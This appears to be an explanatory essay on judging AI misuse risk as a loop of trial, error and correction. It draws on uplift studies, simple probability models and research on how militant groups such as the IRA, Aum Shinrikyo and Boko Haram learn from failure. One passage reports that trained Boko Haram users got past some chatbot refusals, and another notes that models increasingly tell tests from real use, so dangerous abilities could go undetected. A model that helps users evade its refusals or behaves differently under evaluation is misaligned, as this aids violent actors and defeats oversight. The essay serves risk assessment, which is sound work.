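# Evaluating AI misuse risk as a process of trial, error and correction

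## What does it mean to judge misuse risk as a learning loop?

Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group uses an AI system to cause deliberate harm, for example by getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Companies and government institutes try to estimate this risk before a new model's public release. The easiest way is a single-answer test, in which an evaluator asks the model one question and scores its reply. But people who attempt something difficult usually try, fail, look for the reason, change something and try again until they succeed or give up. This cycle is a learning loop. Judging misuse risk as a learning loop means asking how an AI system affects the whole cycle, particularly whether it helps people succeed sooner or enables success for people who would otherwise have quit.

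The difference matters because governments are worried about what people can do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, reports that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether a novice gets meaningful help depends not only on the model's reply but also on what the novice does with it, how that turns out, and whether the novice can make sense of the result.

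### The basic terms

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can give substantial help with serious harm. The term goes back at least to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. A footnote adds that harm on a very large scale is hard to cause and that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause it often fail. If failure is the usual result, the risk depends heavily on what people do after they fail.

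Whether a model's skill is dangerous depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a particular actor's credible path to harm. A novice and a state laboratory face different constraints, so a model that helps one a great deal may add nothing for the other.

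Uplift is how much better, faster or more reliably people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. The baseline is essential, since search engines and libraries already answer many questions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for it:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If people without AI score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. A zero can also be bad luck in a small trial, so an infinite ratio means little without a reasonable number of participants.

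A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what skill and resources, and by what steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends that developers write down the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model is relevant to each task, and the harm itself. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, defines its adversary fairly specifically as someone with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the field and no laboratory, who can query a commercial model repeatedly. Company policies are often vaguer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers. One policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months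 and a million dollars' worth of computing, while others use only labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". A threat model should include time and money because they limit how many times a person can fail and try again.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls that developers use to stop a model from helping to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that they are often brittle, and that few techniques exist for checking whether they work under real conditions. Testing what a model can do is therefore different from testing what its safeguards let through, and neither test measures harm that has happened.

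### How evaluators test for misuse now

Zhang describes three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. In an automated assessment, the model answers multiple-choice or open-ended questions, or works through a longer task on a computer, with little human oversight. LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Such tests are easy to repeat and can cover many topics, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it, and that the reports rarely include a baseline for what the user could have done with a web search. An uplift trial compares people who have AI access with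 people who lack it. It comes closest to measuring how AI changes what people can do, but a large trial can take months, and its result depends on who took part, how long they had and which tasks they attempted.

Those tasks are usually stand-ins, harmless tasks that need skills similar to those a harmful task needs, because nobody can ethically run the harmful task itself. Performance on a stand-in may be a poor predictor of performance on the harmful task. A multi-turn test scores a model over a conversation in which later messages depend on earlier replies, so it can follow a user further than a single-answer test can. But it still ends with the conversation, which may be well before the user tries anything the model suggested.

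### A baker and a difficult loaf

An amateur baker wants to make a good sourdough loaf and bakes once every weekend. The first attempt fails, producing a flat, dense loaf. The baker then has to diagnose the cause, which is often the hard part. The starter may have been weak, or the dough may have needed longer in a cold kitchen. The baker makes a change to correct the problem and tries again the following weekend, repeating the loop until the loaf is good or the baker gives up. An AI system could help with the recipe at the start or with the diagnosis after a bad loaf, and a single-answer test mostly resembles the first kind of help.

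Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. A baker who keeps trying until one succeeds will then need 1/p attempts on average, which is five weekends if p = 0.2 and two if p = 0.5.

Most people do give up at some point, so suppose that after each failure there is a chance q that the baker quits for good. Write S for the chance of ever succeeding. Either the baker succeeds straight away, with probability p, or the baker fails and carries on, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and then faces exactly the same prospects as at the start. So

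S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

which rearranges to

S = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With q = 0.1, the baker with p = 0.2 eventually succeeds about 71% of the time, and the baker with p = 0.5 about 91% of the time.

Suppose good advice raised p from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance of success on a single attempt rose by a factor of 2.5, and the average number of attempts needed by someone who never quits fell by more than half, but the chance of ever succeeding rose by a factor of only about 1.3. All three figures are correct, so an evaluator who measured only one could report a large or a modest uplift from the same advice.

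The gap also depends on the baker's patience. For someone with q = 0.5, who quits after half of all failures, the advice doubles the chance of ever succeeding, from 33% to 67%. Someone who never quits will eventually succeed either way, so the advice only saves time. Advice can also lower q. If a clear explanation of the flat loaf cuts the chance of quitting from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance that the baker with p = 0.2 ever succeeds rises from 71% to 83%, even though the baker is no better at baking.

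Similarly, some scores that evaluators use for models count a task as solved if any one of several tries succeeds. Zhang asks whether allowing five tries or a hundred better reflects a real adversary's time and money. If each try independently has a 20% chance of success, five tries give about a 67% chance of at least one success, and a hundred make it practically certain. But a hundred tries by a model may require only some computing, whereas the baker would need nearly two years to bake a hundred loaves.

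### What the example leaves out

The baker's numbers are invented, so evidence about real groups has to come from elsewhere, such as the interviews with former members of the militant group Boko Haram that Juelich (2026) describes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. A failed attempt at baking also wastes only some flour and a weekend, and nobody gets arrested or hurt.

A bigger omission is learning. The formula gives every loaf the same chance of success, although the reason for diagnosing a failure is to make the next attempt better. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well chance alone explains real records, using 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the careers of startup founders, and the attack records of militant organisations. If success came by chance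 alone, the last failure before a success should look no better than the first. In all three datasets it looked better, though for startups the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. So people do learn. Yet if they simply learned a bit more from each failure, long runs of failure should be rarer than chance predicts, and they were more common.

To account for both facts, Yin and colleagues built a model in which an attempt has many components, such as the budget and preliminary data in a grant proposal. For each component, a person either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or makes a new one of random quality. If the best recent version scores x on a scale from 0 to 1, the person makes a new one with probability (1 − x)^α, so a larger α means more willingness to leave a good component alone. The model has a sharp threshold at k = 1/α. Below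 it, people keep replacing good components and their attempts stop improving, while above it, each attempt builds on earlier ones and the next comes faster. The records fit this fairly well. People who never succeeded had failed about as many times in a row as those who did, but the time between failures differed between the two groups, and this difference was visible as early as the second failure.

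Two bakers with the same p on the first weekend can therefore end up with very different results, and a good notebook may help more than a good recipe. An AI system might serve as the notebook, but this is speculation, because the study's records end in 2017 and include nothing about AI.

Advice can also be wrong. A baker who is told that the oven was too cool, when the problem was the starter, will spend the next weekend on the wrong repair and may then conclude that the oven needs to be even hotter. Bad advice can therefore push p below what it would have been with no advice, and it can also raise q. An AI system that is usually right but always confident could have both effects to some extent.

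### Why a written score does not fix p

Suppose a model answers 90% of written questions about bread correctly. We can't tell from that score what p is for a baker who uses the model.

One reason is that whoever wrote the question has already done the hard part, which is working out which details matter and including them. The baker with a flat loaf doesn't know whether the temperature of the kitchen is worth mentioning. Another reason is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a thing or working beside someone who can do it, and that written instructions don't fully convey. Even if a model correctly describes how dough feels when it is ready, a beginner may still misjudge it.

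Most difficult projects also depend on several steps all going right. If a loaf needs five steps and the baker gets each one right 90% of the time, all five succeed only about 59% of the time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm from misuse likewise often requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. If the obstacle is equipment or materials, better answers from the model may change very little.

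All of this suggests that scores on written tests make models look more dangerous than they are in use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support for this, even in tasks that people do entirely at a keyboard. It found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. The novices weren't getting the best out of the models, so a model's score can't be taken as its users' success rate.

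Zhang and colleagues also argue that a single-answer test can understate the risk. The test gives the model one chance, but a user can describe what went wrong, ask what a word meant, or put the question to a second model and compare. An answer that earns no marks because of one mistake may still be usable once the user has run into the mistake and asked about it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

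These errors may not cancel out. A professional pastry cook who has never made sourdough has the manual skill, can describe a fault and mainly lacks information, so a single-answer score could well understate how much the model helps. Someone who has never baked might get the same excellent replies and still produce a dense, hard loaf, in which case the score would overstate the help.

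## How do militant groups learn from failure?

Learning from failure is harder for a militant group than for a baker working alone. In a militant group, the person who makes a mistake is often not the person who could correct it, and the mistake may kill members or lead the police to the rest. Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have studied how such groups learn, partly to help police and intelligence agencies judge which groups were likely to become more dangerous.

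### Learning as a group

The model closest to the learning loop comes from *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a two-volume study by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They use the idea of organisational learning, borrowed from research on companies, to describe how a group gathers, interprets, stores and passes on lessons so that the lessons outlast individual members. Without this kind of learning, they argue, a group depends on luck, both for its members to have the right skills already and for any change it makes to be a good one.

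The model has four parts. Acquisition is getting information, either from the group's own attempts or from outside, by watching other groups, reading, or recruiting an expert. Interpretation is working out what the information means, including whether a method that used to work still does. Distribution is getting the knowledge to the members who need it. Storage is keeping it in the group after the people who learned it have left, died or gone to prison. Manuals, training courses and routines can store knowledge, though young groups mostly keep it in people's heads.

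The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, learned from failure when it began to build its own mortars. It reportedly started from military reference books. Some of the early mortars went astray and killed civilians, and others killed the members firing them. Members could correct their own handling of the mortars without telling anyone, but only the group's engineers could fix a fault in the design, and somebody had to tell them about it first. After many modifications, mortars became a regular part of the group's arsenal.

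Two arrests show how much learning depends on how a group stores its knowledge. The IRA relied on an American engineer for another weapons project and lost his early results when he was arrested before completing the work. But when its own director of engineering, Gabriel Cleary, was captured in 1987, the group went on improving its weapons during his five years in prison, evidently because enough other people knew what he knew.

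RAND's other four case studies covered Hezbollah, a Lebanese movement with an armed wing; Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in South-East Asia; Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult; and radical environmentalists acting under names such as the Earth Liberation Front. The researchers read published accounts, interviewed academics and officials with direct experience of the groups, and discussed early results with about 25 specialists. The cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because nobody used the model to predict which groups would learn well and then checked the predictions.

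### What manuals leave out

Obtaining instructions is usually only the start of a group's learning. RAND's researchers distinguish explicit knowledge, which a book or blueprint can contain, from tacit knowledge, and almost everything the five groups attempted required both.

Michael Kenney, a political scientist, makes a similar distinction with two Greek words in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and that a writer can break down into small, logical steps. *Métis* is practical skill that people develop gradually by doing the activity, and it depends on the place. Kenney had spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants and dozens of officials and reading court documents.

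Kenney compares two British plots. Medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, while the men whose attacks on London's transport system led to 56 deaths in 2005 were, in his description, petty criminals. He concludes that education is a poor substitute for practical skill. The comparison isn't clean, because two of the 2005 attackers had trained in Pakistan, but it is evidence against the idea that a clever person with a good manual has most of what an attack requires.

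Skills that work in one place may also be of little use in another. Al-Qaeda first chose two experienced fighters as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001. They struggled even to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and finish pilot training. The group gave the role instead to men who had lived in Germany for years.

Written instructions can also be wrong. Kenney told a symposium that many of the recipes then circulating online were incorrect and that page after page contained glaring errors, according to Capital News Service's *Terrorists find wealth of information on the web* (2010). Beginners need instructions most but are less able to spot such errors, and when an attempt fails, they can't easily tell whether the instructions were wrong or they made a mistake in following them.

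For these reasons, *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) disputed the conventional view that the internet allowed terrorists to train without camps or practical experience. Holbrook (2015) examined a single case in detail and similarly found that learning online is harder for individuals in practice than terrorist propaganda makes it appear.

Manuals can still be useful. The radical environmentalists in RAND's study had no central organisation and many inexperienced recruits, so they chose simple tactics that required very little tacit knowledge. Kenney's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that demand a lot of skill. It also concerns the websites of 2010, which couldn't answer questions from someone whose attempt had just failed. Laboratory trials with beginners have started to test whether an AI system that can answer such questions makes up for missing practice.

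### Why money, degrees and documents fell short

Researchers discussing the limits of resources cite Aum Shinrikyo most often. The cult had tens of thousands of members, a lot of money and some followers with scientific training. It tried to make biological and chemical weapons, and in 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the cult's biological and chemical programmes, partly from interviews with members in prison. Its ten summary observations, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), describe the biological programme as a failure and the chemical programme as more capable than even the subway attack suggested. The two programmes had the same leaders and the same money but very different results.

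Some of the cult's trouble came from how it organised its work. Its leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it secret but limited it to the skills of a small circle. The strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a programme, but it also gave control to people whom Danzig and colleagues judge to have been badly placed to make good decisions about it. RAND's researchers add that the cult collected plenty of scientific literature for its biological work but didn't look for people with the relevant practical skill, apparently because it was determined to work everything out for itself.

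Governments have had similar difficulties. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of past state programmes, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), found that acquiring the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's and concludes that results rarely matched the investment. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discussed the book in detail in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied.

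Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge according to how hard it is to pass on. An expert could put some of it into words, but only after direct contact with a learner has revealed what needs explaining. People can pass on the rest only through long collaboration, because it is too complex or too unconscious to put into words. Both kinds depend on particular people in a particular place and can be lost. Aum lost some of its skill when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. After experienced staff retired, even the United States had trouble reproducing a material it had once made for its missile warheads.

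The book also describes how management can waste expertise. The Soviet programme started some twenty years before the American one, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same. Soviet staff worked under constant political interference and sometimes faked results. Iraq preferred party loyalists to competent scientists. A degree in one specialism was also little help in another, even within biology.

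Giving the scientists more freedom didn't reliably solve the problem. South Africa's programme was free of political and military interference, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who took part in the exchange by Eden and colleagues, found the book's explanation of the Soviet case incomplete. He asked how the programme achieved anything if its organisation was the opposite of what science needs, and suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that its successes came from a few directors and politicians who worked around the system, and that no single factor explains any of the programmes. Her reply may be right, but it is difficult to check because her framework has about eight interacting factors and only five cases, too few to separate the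 effect of management from that of secrecy, money or staff.

Hymans also questioned Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's standard for success, which is a tested weapon that can cause mass casualties. South Africa's programme failed by that standard, but Hymans points out that it succeeded in its main task of supplying weapons for assassinations. A group that fails by the standards of a military programme may still be able to kill people, so the book is better evidence about large-scale harm than about harm in general.

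### What a failure costs

Death is the most obvious risk of learning by trial and error. Early in the Provisional IRA's campaign, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. Jemaah Islamiyah also lost members to accidents, and almost half of the 38 bombs it planted on Christmas Eve 2000 failed to go off. Both groups later improved, which RAND attributes to practice, training and formal reviews of past operations. RAND also reports that fewer IRA members died per bombing over time.

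A failure can also lead to arrests and lost supplies. Cleary was captured during a failed attempt to import arms, so the IRA lost both the cargo and its director of engineering. An attack that hits the wrong people can turn a group's own supporters against it. An ambitious project that fails wastes people and money that the group could have used for something it already knew how to do, which is why RAND's researchers say that trying to learn something new can make a group less dangerous.

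Practice carries similar risks. Kenney writes in his National Institute of Justice article that militants need to practise to become competent, but practising exposes them to surveillance. If they practise less, they make more mistakes, which an alert police officer may also notice. Some trainers reduced the risk by letting students use what they had learned only on the last day. This probably made the camps safer, but it left students no chance to correct their mistakes.

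Aum got away with far more. According to Danzig and colleagues, repeated accidents in both of its programmes never persuaded the cult to stop. The Japanese police were remarkably slow to pursue it, yet occasional police action, or just the expectation of it, badly disrupted the work. The cult kept trying, but each interruption lengthened the loop of trial, error and correction.

How a group treats members who fail also affects how well it learns. The IRA's leaders were reportedly more inclined to defend a unit whose experiment had gone wrong than to punish it. This sometimes damaged the group's wider strategy, but members remained willing to try things. Aum's leaders persuaded, isolated or killed dissidents. Few members would probably have reported that a project wasn't working.

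### Finding the cause in secret

A group that survives a failure still has to work out why it happened, and secrecy makes this harder. Patrizio Peci, a leader of the Italian Red Brigades quoted in RAND's research, recalled that when the group was small, its members studied and debated at length the mistakes that had led to arrests. As it grew and split into separate compartments, these discussions stopped and people did more or less as they liked. The compartments protected members when others were arrested, but also kept them from hearing about mistakes made elsewhere in the group.

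The IRA faced the same choice when it reorganised into small cells. The change was never complete, because members still had to meet to pass on skills that could only be taught from person to person. The group accepted some risk of infiltration to keep learning.

Covert state programmes had a similar problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her reply to Eden and colleagues that secrecy pushes a programme towards bad organisation and bad science. Scientists elsewhere rely on outsiders to find their errors, but few outsiders see the work of a secret programme. If the staff are also afraid, a false report of success may go unchallenged for a long time.

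Even an honest group may not be able to tell what went wrong. Researchers on organisations call the difficulty of linking an outcome to its cause "causal ambiguity", and RAND's researchers think militant groups are especially prone to it. An explosion destroys much of the evidence about why a device worked badly. If several units change their methods at the same time, nobody can be sure which change affected the outcome.

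Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, is an extreme example of someone making a doubtful diagnosis of failure. According to one of the reviews by Eden and colleagues, he came to suspect that American statements about how easy biological weapons were to make had been a trick to get terrorist groups to waste their time. His followers could not use that explanation to find anything to fix.

RAND's definition of learning includes only changes that benefit the group, so it tends to hide cases in which a group draws the wrong conclusion from a failure. A group may gather information about what went wrong, discuss it, circulate a conclusion and write it into a manual, and still be wrong. Under the definition, that group hasn't learned, but its next attempt may be worse than if it had never discussed the failure.

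Militant groups seem to diagnose their failures better when they have time, safety and stable membership. RAND's researchers saw a clear divide between groups that had somewhere safe to experiment and those that didn't. They also single out an IRA unit in South Armagh, on the Irish border, whose members worked together for many years. It made fewer mistakes than other IRA units and lost fewer people to arrest. The researchers take this as evidence that stable membership builds skill. That is plausible, but the unit may also have been stable because making few mistakes kept its members out of prison.

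### How inventive are militant groups?

The researchers disagree about how capable militant groups are. RAND describes the IRA as a capable organisation that, by officials' estimates, learned to use more than thirty kinds of weapon. Kenney is much less impressed. In the National Institute of Justice interview *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), he rejected the image of the "superterrorist", the brilliant planner of mass violence. His fieldwork found militants who often lacked the practical skill to carry out attacks in Western cities.

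Danzig is wary of taking comfort from terrorist groups' incompetence. At the launch of the Aum study, he said that these groups can look almost laughable when they fail, but he compared their repeated attempts to Russian roulette, in which a loaded chamber eventually comes up. Fox News' *Study*, which reported the remarks, noted that experts dispute how hard such weapons are to make. The summary that Wittes reprinted also treats a group's failures as a warning that it may succeed if it persists. Hymans, however, saw no cause for panic, and he dismissed the idea of a lone terrorist producing a weapon of mass destruction in a basement as a Hollywood fantasy.

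The disagreement is partly about what kind of learning people mean. RAND's researchers distinguish continuous improvement, in which a group gets better at something it already does, from discontinuous change, in which it takes up something new. Most of the IRA's and Jemaah Islamiyah's progress was continuous improvement, and even the IRA's new weapons often drew on skills it had built up with earlier ones. Aum's biological programme was a discontinuous change, in a field where the cult had little relevant experience. One can consistently believe that militant groups are good at continuous improvement and usually bad at discontinuous change, and the published cases fit that view fairly well.

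Russian roulette is a good analogy for persistence but not for learning, because studying one attempt doesn't improve the odds of the next. Help with diagnosing its failures might have made Aum considerably more dangerous if the group mainly benefited from repeated tries, but might have saved it only some time if it was already learning from each failure. The published observations don't show which was the case.

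Philip Egert, another reviewer in the discussion by Eden and colleagues, argues that militant groups constantly weigh an uncertain project that may take years against a cheap and familiar method that works now. A group that never attempts anything new may be incapable of it, or may have sensibly decided that it doesn't need to. Outsiders who look only at its attacks can't easily tell which is true. Interviews can sometimes help, and those with former Boko Haram members have become part of the 2026 debate about whether AI changes how groups weigh these options.

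### The groups that leave records

This evidence comes from a small and unusual set of groups. RAND's researchers chose groups with a reputation for innovation and didn't study poor learners in detail. They mention a few in a footnote, such as the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about a hundred members, lasted two years and never recovered from the capture of its leaders. Many groups carried out one attack or a handful and then disappeared.

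This kind of selection can make groups look as if they have learned when they haven't. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 groups each have a 20% chance of success at every attempt, and that each failure has a 50% chance of ending the group. No group learns anything, so the 20% never changes. On average, 20 groups will succeed at the first attempt, 13 will succeed after one or more failures, and 67 will disappear. A researcher who studied only the 13 would see early failure followed by success in every case, and could easily conclude that each group had learned from its failures.

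The attack records that Yin and colleagues analysed partly guard against this, because they cover far more groups and show improvement between the first failure and the last. But the records don't show what the groups thought had gone wrong. RAND's researchers had the same gap in their material. They found a fair amount about how groups obtained information but almost nothing in the open literature about how groups interpreted it, which is the part of the model that matters most after a failure.

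Operations that a group cancelled or the police quietly prevented may leave no public record. When the police's role is hidden, an analyst may wrongly attribute the failure to the group's incompetence, and so may the group itself.

The sources have biases. Some of what researchers know about the IRA comes from memoirs by former members, including Sean O'Callaghan, who had been an informer. Court records describe people who were caught and include what prosecutors needed to prove. Danzig and colleagues had rare access to senior Aum members, but the interviews began in 2008, thirteen years after the subway attack, and the interviewees were prisoners describing their own crimes.

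Aum is also an unusual group to generalise from. It was the only terrorist organisation in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, and she says in her reply to Eden and colleagues that its resources and stable surroundings made it operate more like a state than like most terrorist groups. A group on the run would have fewer resources and less time, and might fail because of problems Aum never faced.

The researchers also don't share a single account of what learning is. *Terrorist Learning* argues that earlier work examined only parts of the process, and it proposes its own framework. Most of the case material is old. RAND's project ended in 2004 and Kenney's article appeared in 2010, so neither could observe a group that could describe a failed attempt to an AI system and ask what to change.

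## Does AI shorten militant groups' trial and error?

The militant groups in RAND's and Kenney's research learned from manuals, trainers and one another. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has since studied Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in north-east Nigeria that could also ask a chatbot for help. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, on 10 July 2026. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

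Juelich writes that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, possibly because the interview dates were confused with the years the former members were describing.

The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI for a wide range of practical work, but much weaker evidence that AI made the group's failures fewer, shorter or cheaper.

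### What the former members described

Boko Haram has split into two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad. Former members of both said their faction had set up a specialist AI team behind the front line, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The teams trained commanders, asked AI systems questions and turned the answers into advice for the chain of command. They used ordinary commercial products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

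Much of the know-how came from foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, who visited the camps to train selected commanders and kept helping them afterwards. Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one with some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The rival faction got its training through different contacts. In an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the group had "institutionalised" its use of AI, which extended well beyond a few curious commanders.

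Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They passed questions to a commander or the AI team, who asked the chatbot and sent back the answer. This arrangement has the same weakness that the IRA's engineers faced. The person typing the question may not have seen the failure, so the chatbot's answer can't account for details that a fighter forgets or is afraid to report.

The former members said they had used AI before, during and after operations. Beforehand, they asked about captured equipment they couldn't identify and about weapons that weren't working. Afterwards, they reviewed what had gone wrong and asked for improvements. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but trained users got past some refusals. Juelich didn't assess whether they could get past the latest safeguards.

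One former fighter recalled an operation in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. The fighter said AI helped the group learn that a much smaller force sometimes makes more sense. This account includes a failure, a diagnosis and a correction, which is most of a learning loop. But a commander might well have drawn the same conclusion from those losses without AI.

### The trench and the motorcycles

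Arise News recounts another episode from the study step by step. A defensive trench frustrated the group's assault on a military base. Members had seen a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, and they asked AI tools how to do something similar, giving basic facts about their motorcycles and the distance. The group's mechanics then modified the motorcycles, and fighters rehearsed the manoeuvre before using it in operations.

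AI contributed to only part of this. The trench was in plain view, so nobody needed help diagnosing the problem, and the idea for the correction came from the film. The chatbot helped turn that idea into steps. Without it, working out those steps might have taken the mechanics some time and left a few riders with broken bones.

Mechanics still had to do the work, and riders still had to learn to land through physical practice, which takes tacit knowledge. The important feedback came from the rehearsals. A rider who fell short would have discovered something that wasn't in the chatbot's answer, and the AI team could then have asked it a better question.

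Estimating how much trial and error AI saved here would require knowing how many rehearsals went wrong and how many would have gone wrong without it. The task was clearly possible without a chatbot, since stunt riders were jumping motorcycles over obstacles long before chatbots existed, but the mechanics might have needed another week or another six months.

The episode is also an easy case in one respect, because a trench makes it obvious why an assault failed. A weapon that works only on some days is much harder to diagnose, and the group's description to the chatbot may leave out the detail that explains the failures.

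### Four ways to shorten the loop

AI could shorten a militant group's trial and error by reducing the number of attempts, speeding up diagnosis, making failures safer, or helping the group keep and share its lessons. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

The simplest way AI could shorten trial and error is by reducing the number of attempts a group needs. If advice prevents a mistake, each attempt is more likely to succeed. Asking about unfamiliar equipment is a plausible example, because a correct answer usually exists already and the group only has to find it. Former members repeatedly described practical gains of this kind, including better-coordinated attacks. But their recollections that things went better don't establish that groups needed fewer attempts, which would require a count.

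AI could help a group diagnose a failure faster, but this saves time only if the group is waiting for a diagnosis. Former members called AI "a go-to problem-solver", in Juelich's words, quoted in ADF Magazine. A chatbot can suggest several causes for a fault at any hour, including some that nobody in the camp had considered. But if the group needs two months to replace what it lost, getting an explanation in a minute instead of a week would not bring the next attempt forward.

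In the best-known line from the interviews, a former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). There is good historical evidence that trial and error can kill, including the Provisional IRA's early losses to its own bombs. A mistake caught in a conversation with an AI kills nobody and uses up no supplies. Even without becoming more skilled, a group could therefore survive more of its failures and get more chances to correct them. The claim about accuracy is only the fighter's impression, and a detailed, fluent answer can seem accurate to someone who has no way to check it.

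The interviews are most informative about how groups keep and share lessons. A former member could directly observe whether an AI team existed, who trained it and who could ask it questions, but not how a particular answer affected a particular attack. HSToday concludes that these arrangements, which RAND's researchers would call storage, make the capability more durable than any single member's knowledge.

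The arrangement also has weak points. A chatbot can replace some of a dead expert's general knowledge of machinery, but it has no record of the group's recent attempts unless someone wrote them down and supplies the notes. The AI teams also depended on foreign contacts for help with accounts and subscriptions. A faction that loses its trainer or its accounts could suffer a setback like the IRA's after the arrest of its American engineer.

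### What an answer doesn't supply

Materials are the most obvious obstacle that a chatbot doesn't remove. It may suggest a substitute or a supplier, but somebody still has to obtain the material, pay for it and move it without attracting attention. People also have to practise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a CSIS brief by the terrorism researcher Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, adds other obstacles: trust, coordination, financing and experience. Byman and Subrahmanian write that many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and that AI can't remove these problems.

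How much these obstacles matter depends on how much of the loop they take up. In an invented example, a group that needs 10 weeks for each attempt and has 40 weeks before the authorities break it up can make four attempts. If each has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 59%.

Suppose that AI makes diagnosis instantaneous. If diagnosis previously took one of the ten weeks, the group still has time for only four complete attempts, so its chance of success doesn't change. If diagnosis took five weeks, the group can now make eight attempts, and its chance of at least one success rises to about 83%. Because the same AI can have such different effects, an evaluator would have to know how the group spends its time to predict them, and that information is much harder to get than a model's score.

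Better advice may reduce these obstacles somewhat, so that a group wastes fewer materials or needs fewer rehearsals. Byman and Subrahmanian note that AI can help users iterate by suggesting ideas, explaining problems and advising on how to overcome them. But they think this improves planning rather than replacing an organisation.

### Skill and detection

A group may also run out of time because the police find it. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two ways future AI could increase the risk from bomb plots. AI could make plotters more skilled by giving them better help than they could otherwise get. It could also make them harder to detect, either by advising them on how to avoid capture or by removing their need to contact other people for support.

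AI may make plotters harder to detect, an effect that is easy to overlook in a test of technical knowledge. Some plotters now get help over the internet from more experienced terrorists, who can look at a problem, suggest a remedy and adapt the advice to the person asking. GovAI's report finds parallels with what AI systems are starting to do. If a plotter can get the same help from an AI system, the police lose a chance to intercept the conversation or have an undercover officer join it. This matters because law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots.

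A small extension of the baker's formula shows how much it could matter. Suppose that before every attempt the police have a chance d of catching the group, which ends its efforts, and that an attempt which goes ahead succeeds with probability p. The group keeps trying until it succeeds or the police catch it. If S is the chance that it ever succeeds, then

S = (1 − d)p + (1 − d)(1 − p)S

which rearranges to

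S / (1 − S) = p(1 − d) / d

The left-hand side is the odds of success. Doubling p doubles these odds, while halving d always more than doubles them. With p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the group eventually succeeds about 17% of the time. Doubling its skill raises that to about 29%, and halving the chance of detection raises it to about 38%.

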